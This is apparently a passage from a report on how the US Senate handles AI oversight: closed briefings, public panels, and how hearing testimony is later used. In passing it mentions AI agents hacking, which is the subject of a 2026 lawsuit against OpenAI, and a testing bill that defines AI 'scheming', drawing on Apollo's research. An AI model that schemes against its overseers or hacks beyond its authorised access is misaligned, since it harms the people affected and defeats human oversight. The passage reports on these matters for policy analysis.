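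Senators may also ask more basic questions in private, because no one will broadcast them. If Park is right that members grandstand to win votes, they have less reason to do it without an audience. But a company can also make a confident claim with no outside expert there to correct it. Committees can limit this by discussing secrets in a closed session and then publishing the speakers' names, the main claims and any commitments the companies made.

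Sanders scheduled a one-hour private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, so senators would hear from critics and an investigator without the companies' influence, but would not hear the companies' reply.

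Sanders announced his proposed ban 13 days before the briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted it. The briefing might have been intended to win over other senators, but Stan's article appeared before the event, so it can't show who attended or whether anyone changed their mind.

Informal events were useful to Sanders because he was in the minority in 2026 and could not choose the topics of committee hearings. He had already held a public one in April, livestreaming a 75-minute panel with Tegmark and researchers from Montreal and Beijing. Such an event can reach the public as well as a hearing can, but a senator acting alone can't compel anyone to attend, and the discussion doesn't enter a committee's official record.

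### How people use a hearing record

The most obvious use of a hearing record is to check claims later. For example, the Senate printed both the written and spoken versions of Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons, so readers can compare their wording and check them against later evidence, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues. Readers can do the same with an executive's forecast at an Insight Forum only if someone present wrote it down and published it.

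Testimony also puts speakers' positions on record. Altman can explain why he turned against prior approval in 2025, but he can't deny that he asked for a licensing agency in 2023. Witnesses sometimes quote themselves to support a later argument. In November 2026, Hickok and Rotenberg argued for new hearings by quoting Hickok's 2023 warning that the country lacked the laws and expertise it needed.

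Senators can use old testimony to question new witnesses. At a September 2024 hearing, Hawley asked Toner whether Altman's earlier description of OpenAI's safety tests was accurate. Hawley opened a formal investigation in 2026, but the researchers' warnings he cited were public statements made outside Congress. If he obtains the company documents he asked for, he could compare them with what Altman told senators in 2023.

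It is harder to show that bill drafters used the record. Neither the whistleblower bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill cites a hearing. The testing bill's definition of scheming comes closest to showing such use, but the senators' staff could have taken it from Apollo's published research rather than from its report in the House record.

Courts sometimes consult hearings when the meaning of a law is unclear, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier models for them to interpret. Testimony might also help a plaintiff in a negligence suit show which dangers a company's leaders knew about. The lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' hacking began on 29 September 2026, the day before the witnesses spoke to senators, so the original complaint could not have drawn on their testimony.
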